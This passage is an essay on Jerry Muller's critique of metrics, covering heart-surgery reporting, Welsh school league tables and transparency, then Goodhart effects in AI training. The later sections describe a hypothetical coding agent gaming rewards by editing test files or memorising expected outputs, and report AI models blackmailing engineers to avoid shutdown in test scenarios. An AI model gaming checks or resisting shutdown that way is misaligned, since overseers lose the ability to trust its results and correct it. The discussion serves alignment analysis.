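Muller's main example of harm from published scores is heart surgery. In 1989, New York State began reporting death rates after coronary bypass operations by hospital and by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In The American Interest, Muller writes that some surgeons turned away patients with poor prospects to protect their scores, a practice known as creaming: "The patients died, but the metrics improved."

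One study found that New York's adjusted death rate fell from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that reporting can improve care. In his interview with SAP, Muller says instead that deaths fell because doctors became less willing to treat high-risk patients.

The review Muller relies on in his essay supports neither explanation well. In *Do Cardiology Quality Measures Actually Improve Patient Outcomes?*, Chatterjee and Joynt (2014) point out that deaths fell by comparable amounts in states without public reporting. They call the evidence on whether bypass surgeons avoided risky patients equivocal. In one study, more New York patients went to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio after reporting began, possibly because local surgeons were refusing them. In another, New York's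 bypass patients became riskier, although hospitals may have started recording their illnesses more carefully.

Chatterjee and Joynt found stronger evidence of avoidance in angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery from the inside. Heart-attack patients were significantly less likely to have the procedure in the three states that required public reporting. Those states also had a higher death rate among patients with a particularly dangerous type of heart attack, though the death rate among all heart-attack patients did not differ. New York patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood, were less than half as likely to have an angioplasty as those elsewhere. In a survey, 89 per cent of New York's specialists said reporting had influenced their decisions about whether to treat critically ill patients.

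Chatterjee and Joynt found little evidence that publishing results improved heart care more than measuring them did, which supports Muller's preference for using metrics diagnostically. They left the net effect open because nobody had run a randomised trial and the existing studies could have missed a small or moderate benefit. Leivaditis and colleagues are somewhat more favourable. They find modest gains in outcomes but describe avoidance of risky patients as the most consistently documented harm. They also report that doctors avoided fewer such patients where authorities left cases of cardiogenic shock out of the published figures, so officials can reduce the harm without ending publication.

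### Welsh schools without league tables

The strongest evidence against Muller comes from Wales, where the government stopped publishing schools' exam results. In 1992 the UK government began publishing the results of every secondary school in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into league tables. In July 2001 the new Welsh government, which had taken over education policy, abolished the tables in Wales, partly because it believed that teachers and the public did not support them. Pupils in both countries kept following the same curriculum and taking the same kind of exams at 16, called GCSEs.

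Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, used England as the comparison. They calculated how much Welsh results changed after abolition and subtracted the change in England over the same years:

effect = (Wales after − Wales before) − (England after − England before)

The "before" group had taken their exams before the announcement, and the "after" group had not yet chosen their exam courses. Relative to England, Welsh pupils lost a total of 1.92 GCSE grades each across all their subjects. The share of pupils with at least five good passes, which newspapers used for their rankings, fell by 3.4 percentage points. Burgess and colleagues compare the damage to optimistic estimates of the benefit of cutting class sizes by about 30 per cent. Their 2013 version in the *Journal of Public Economics* keeps the main finding. The University of Bristol, where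 Burgess worked, credits publicity about the research with helping to reverse the policy in 2011.

Muller could reply that English schools were gaming the tables and Welsh schools had stopped. Burgess and colleagues tested for this by looking at a measure that the tables left out, and found a similar fall. That makes simple gaming of the headline figure an unlikely explanation. But both measures came from exams, so if Welsh teachers used their freedom to spend more time on things that no exam covers, the study would show the fall in exam results but not the benefits of that teaching.

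Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect, so their teachers apparently did not need the pressure, but the other schools did worse without it. In Cardiff, 12 of 17 secondary schools kept reporting their headline results on their websites or in their annual reports. The five that did not had significantly lower results, so voluntary reporting failed where parents had most reason to want the information.

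Surgeons' greater freedom to choose easier cases may explain some of the difference between surgeons and schools. A surgeon can decline a patient, but an oversubscribed state school in England or Wales had to allocate places mainly by where children lived. Burgess and colleagues found no sign that abolishing the tables reduced the sorting of pupils by ability or poverty. Schools with little control over whom they teach have more reason to raise their scores by improving the teaching.

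### What outsiders are owed

The economist Pierre Lemieux, reviewing Muller's book for the Cato Institute, argues that citizens are owed openness even if it makes work worse. A barber who displeases customers loses money, so customers don't need to see the barber's records. But taxpayers cannot refuse to pay for national defence, and no price shows whether they think it worth the cost. Lemieux concludes that government must measure what it spends and achieves, and must decide on defence spending in the open. He regards Muller's objections as "moot" for public goods of this kind.

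Lemieux's argument for transparency is strong for budgets and results, because taxpayers cannot judge what they are paying for without them. It is weaker for every stage of a negotiation. A taxpayer who wants to know what a treaty cost may also want it to succeed, and could reasonably agree to wait for the details. Lemieux also concedes that metrics devised by governments tend to be especially inefficient, so taxpayers may learn less from them than he hopes.

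In an essay for The American Interest, Cain says that some minimum level of transparency is essential to democracy, because citizens need enough information to hold officials accountable. He objects to "in-process" transparency, which covers whom officials consulted and what they said about the alternatives. If officials must preserve every email for the public, he expects them to have their frank discussions in person or by telephone, where they leave no record. He also doubts that ordinary citizens are the ones monitoring officials, because interest groups have more time and more at stake. These groups can use each opportunity to delay a decision they dislike.

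Cain's example is San Francisquito Creek in California, which flooded in 1998 and caused $20 million in damage. Local governments proposed floodwalls, but 17 years later they still lacked the approvals to build them. Outside groups had used the public comment process to raise questions about silt behind a dam, an endangered bird and walking paths. City officials suspected that some of these groups were using the delay to bargain for other goals. The example shows the harm that can come from letting outsiders intervene repeatedly, rather than just watch. Openness was only part of the reason for the delay, because several agencies also had to approve the project separately.

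The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that transparency can do harm even if nobody obstructs anything. His paper *Transparency is Surveillance* starts from Onora O'Neill's argument that experts who must explain themselves to the public will invent acceptable reasons and hide the real ones. Nguyen thinks that transparency can also change what experts do. They often act on reasons that only someone with their training can follow, and if they must justify everything to outsiders, they may choose the action that is easier to explain. Newcomers in the Federal Reserve study may therefore have used more figures partly because figures are easy to defend in public, and not only because they had prepared better.

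Nguyen's main cases are experts such as doctors, scientists and teachers. He sets elected politicians aside because they are supposed to act for the public and their work usually needs less specialised knowledge. His argument therefore supports Muller more on surgeons and central bankers than on Congress. Nguyen also insists that people often have good reason to distrust experts, and that transparency exposes bias and corruption as well as inhibiting skill. He thinks oversight is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt or biased and the people watching them are careful and well-intentioned.

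Some of Muller's best evidence of harm comes from heart surgery, but the field also shows why patients might refuse to leave judgments about surgeons' results to the profession. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, concerns about excess deaths in children's heart surgery went unaddressed for years. Surgeons had long reviewed their results among themselves, but this did not protect the children at Bristol. According to Leivaditis and colleagues, the public inquiry that followed recommended publishing results for individual consultants.

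## Applying the advice to the objectives of AI systems

Muller discusses AI as a tool for experts. In SAP's *Stop metrics mania*, the interviewer cites research suggesting that AI trained on photographs can diagnose skin cancer more accurately than experienced dermatologists. Muller says this is a useful way to apply data. He thinks AI is best at finding "clearly measurable but overlooked variables" that even an expert would miss, and at helping where one person's experience is too limited for good intuition. He made a similar concession earlier about pooled data and rare disorders. He adds that algorithms cannot provide vision or ideas, or build a sense of common purpose within a company.

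Experts sometimes overlook a variable because it means little. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study that searched medical records for factors that predict a stroke. Several of the best predictors, such as accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, made no sense as risk factors. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the tests and received the diagnosis, rather than who had suffered a stroke, so the model had largely picked out people who use health care a lot. Muller's question about whether a figure is a good proxy therefore also applies to the variables AI finds.

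In the interview, Muller does not discuss what an AI system's objective should be, meaning the quantity that training pushes the system to increase or reduce. Other writers have connected metrics with AI objectives, and some cite him, though Thomas and Uminsky do not. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, mentions "the tyranny of metrics" in universities just before Thomas and Uminsky's warning about AI, and later quotes the last point of Muller's checklist. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, cite his book for the point that indicators can displace an institution's purpose. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* makes the comparison in the other direction, treating competition in society as a process like the optimisation of an AI system.

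### When the measure is the target from the start

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a cost function, a formula that scores its errors. Thomas and Uminsky point out that the measure is therefore, by definition, the target from the start. A hospital, by contrast, may record waiting times for years before a minister turns them into a target. Thomas and Uminsky conclude that AI heightens the usual risks of metrics. One of their examples is essay-grading software used in at least 22 American states. It looks mainly at features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and gives high scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words.

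Not every objective fails. A chess program that wins more games is a better chess program, because winning is the goal itself. The danger arises when the objective is only a proxy for the goal, as it must be for most useful tasks.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend that organisations use several metrics, combine them with qualitative accounts of people's experience, and involve the people whom the system will affect, starting with the design of the metrics. The last two recommendations are close to Muller's advice about judgment and about who should develop the measures. The first is harder to apply to training. Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining the metrics into a single score, but a cost function has to produce a single number. A developer who wants code to be readable as well as correct must decide how many failed tests to accept in exchange for readability, and the weighted total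 is then another proxy. Separate metrics are more useful when a company is deciding whether to release a system.

### How a good proxy fails under strong optimisation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the problem with a simple model:

M = G + ξ

Here G is how good something really is, M is its measured score, and ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If a candidate scores 3, its G and ξ must add up to 3. Since the two have the same distribution, each contributes half on average, so the candidate is probably good, but its expected G is only 1.5. Expected G still rises with the score, so it makes sense to choose the top scorer.

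The result changes if the error has a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a case in which G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so huge errors are rare but still occur. With the values they use for one of their graphs, a perfect candidate (G = 1) is 5.7 times as likely as a worthless one (G = 0) to score above 2. It is only 1.3 times as likely to score above 10, and its advantage almost disappears for scores above 100, because any candidate that scores so high must have an enormous error. As selection becomes stricter, the expected G rises at first, then falls sharply and ends near 0.5, the value that random choice would give.

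A high correlation between measure and goal gives little protection in such cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure underestimated this drift, but its correlation with the true goal across the possible algorithms was still 0.8. Among 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the highest score on the true goal was 56,539. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal.

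The formulas assume that the error and the goal are independent, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang accept is probably untrue of real systems. Dependence can make the outcome worse, because the expected value of the goal can fall without limit if the largest errors occur where the true results are worst. Muller mostly explains failed metrics by the motives of people who want a reward or fear a penalty. In this model, strict selection on an imperfect measure is enough to cause harm without any such motive.

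### A coding agent rewarded for passing tests

A hypothetical example shows how far Muller's checklist helps. A company is training a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs, to fix bugs. After each attempt, the company runs automated tests and sets the agent's reward to the share that pass.

Training changes the agent in response to the reward, so the measure faces the same pressure as one applied to employees. This is true even though software is inanimate, and Muller thinks people can measure inanimate things reliably. The company wants programs that work, that are secure and that other programmers can maintain, but the tests cover only part of this. An agent could pass by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers, or by editing the file that contains the tests. A worthless program would then get a perfect score, so the measure would be most wrong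 where the company's goal was least met. Goal diversion could also happen without cheating, if the agent wrote correct programs that were too tangled for anyone to maintain.

The company could keep a second set of tests out of training. If the agent passed 98 per cent of the training tests and 70 per cent of the held-out ones, engineers would know that the first figure overstated its ability and could study the failures. This is the closest equivalent to diagnostic use, because engineers learn from the result and it has no effect on the agent's reward. The held-out score becomes less reliable if the company trains 50 versions and releases the one that scores best on it, since the company is then selecting on that score too.

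Muller's question about cost also applies. Automatic tests take seconds, while an experienced programmer may need half an hour to review a repair, so the company can afford to review only a sample. His advice on who should design the measure partly applies. The company can consult the programmers who maintain the software, who know which faults matter, and its customers, who know which failures hurt them. But Muller also wants staff to take part so that they will believe in the measure, and the company does not need the agent's consent. His last point, that metrics cannot solve every problem, is a reason to leave the final decision on important repairs to a person if successive sets of tests keep failing in the same way.

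Muller's main remedy for high-stakes use of metrics does not apply to training an AI agent with rewards. If a hospital stops linking surgeons' pay to their patients' death rates, the surgeons will still operate, guided by their training and professional ethics. But this kind of AI training stops if the company removes the agent's reward, so the company needs some objective, though it can choose a better one or push less hard towards it.

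Some methods optimise a metric less aggressively. Manheim recommends using some metrics to set a good-enough standard instead of a value to maximise, though he warns that people may become complacent once they reach it. Thomas and Uminsky mention a technical version called a quantilizer, which chooses at random among alternatives, favouring the better ones, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. A quantilizer gives up some performance, and its safety depends on how well its designers understand the range of actions it chooses from.

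### Making the tests harder to game

Manheim also discusses four ways to protect a metric from gaming:

- **Secrecy.** People cannot aim at a measure they do not know, though they can still pursue the goal if they understand it. But they gradually work out what earns rewards, so secrecy works best for measures that an organisation uses once and then replaces, like exam questions.
- **Randomisation.** If the weights on different measures are uncertain, exploiting any one of them pays less. Random weights also fit the goal less well, and people may find them unfair.
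- **Diversification.** Extra measures can cover neglected parts of the goal, but the evaluator has to protect each of them from gaming. Testing more school subjects does not help if pupils cheat in every test.
- **Specification after the fact.** An evaluator who chooses the measure once the work is finished can ignore or punish gaming. This delays feedback and gives the evaluator room for favouritism or corruption.

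These trade-offs change when the metric trains an AI system. Secrecy is of little use during training, because over many thousands of attempts the system learns from its rewards what scores well. Secrecy is much more useful for held-out tests, which give no reward. Randomisation becomes more attractive, because nobody's pay depends on the result, so the complaint of unfairness is much weaker. The company in the example could draw different tests for each attempt and have a programmer inspect a random sample of repairs. Diversification has the same weakness as in schools. A thousand extra tests add no protection if the agent can edit the file that holds them. Specification after the fact is awkward in training, because the agent cannot learn from an attempt until the company has scored it.

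### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an example of a measure losing its value in training. In earlier research, it had put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out, mostly in experiments on older Claude models.

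Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

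The developers had more success with a different kind of material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. It produced the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on it had the best overall result on a separate audit of misbehaviour. The two methods would have looked equally good without this held-out audit, so the developers used it to decide which to prefer, which is how Muller wants diagnostic measures to be used.

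The study also qualifies the contrast between a surgeon and an AI system. Before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, Kutasov and colleagues trained some models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. In one experiment, a large set of such material cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore give a model something like a professional ethic before they start to reward it. But the second experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from gaming a reward that encouraged it to do so.

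### Machine judgment in place of metrics

Since Muller prefers judgment to numbers, a developer might try to replace the tests with an expert's opinion. No company can pay people to judge millions of attempts, so in practice the judge would often be another AI model. Kutasov and colleagues tried a version of this when they used a model that predicts human preferences to choose their training examples. This worked even worse than selecting the examples in which the AI behaved well. They attribute the result to the preference model being poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such dilemmas.

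*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judgment on a harder task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and almost all the models were statistically close to chance.

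The models did poorly, given that experts saw a clear difference within each of these pairs. Each model's result also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Both might do better with more time and better tools. For now, the test is a good reason for developers not to let a model's opinion decide which safety research to pursue. It does not show that models are equally poor judges of code, which they can run.

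You and colleagues think that even close agreement with human judges would be the wrong aim for AI in scientific peer review. Reviewers have too little time to check most claims, so their scores are themselves proxies, and a model that predicts them will copy their blind spots. They want AI to check the evidence instead, for example by rerunning code or repeating an experiment with different random settings. They express the benefit as:

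correlation between score and truth = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

Here q is the share of judgment that rests on real checks, and r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true quality. If r is 1, as in the earlier example with normal distributions, the correlation is 0.71 without checks and 0.89 when q is one half. The formula treats every score as a blend of checking and guesswork. If reviewers instead checked half the papers fully and guessed about the rest, the correlation would be only 0.82. In addition, You and colleagues recommend random audits of accepted papers, because even a small chance of an audit makes it riskier to rely on results that would not survive one.

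Checking has limits even in mathematics, which You et al. treat as a field where decisive checks can settle what is true. Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true, and a solved problem is only a proxy for that understanding. They can gain it by studying a correct proof, so the proxy and the goal are still connected. But a company that judges its models by the number of problems they solve has little reason to pay for that study. This is goal diversion without anyone gaming the metric, and a more reliable proof checker would not prevent it.

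### Whether to disclose metrics and tests

Developers have good reason to keep test questions private, because a model may learn a published test from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so the training data could not have described them. The case for hiding an objective depends on who might game it. If a video site reveals how it ranks videos, people can promote their own with fake clicks and reviews. But hiding the coding agent's objective from the public would not stop the agent from exploiting it.

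*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) sets out the case for disclosure. Computer security experts have long held that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works, and that outside scrutiny helps find its faults. Hall and colleagues accept that disclosing an AI system's metrics can make them easier to game. But they argue that anyone who studies the system without knowing its metrics is likely to have a seriously incomplete understanding of it, and may be unable to investigate concerns such as bias. They know of no good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful simply because people know how it works.

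Developers can meet much of this concern by treating objectives and test questions differently. Outsiders need to know what training rewarded and what kinds of behaviour the tests covered, but they don't need the current questions if they can inspect old ones once the developer has replaced them. For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues have published their method and results but share the test only with AI safety researchers who apply for access. However, two of the team's three members work at Anthropic, whose models are among those they test, so an independent body would be a better keeper of the questions.
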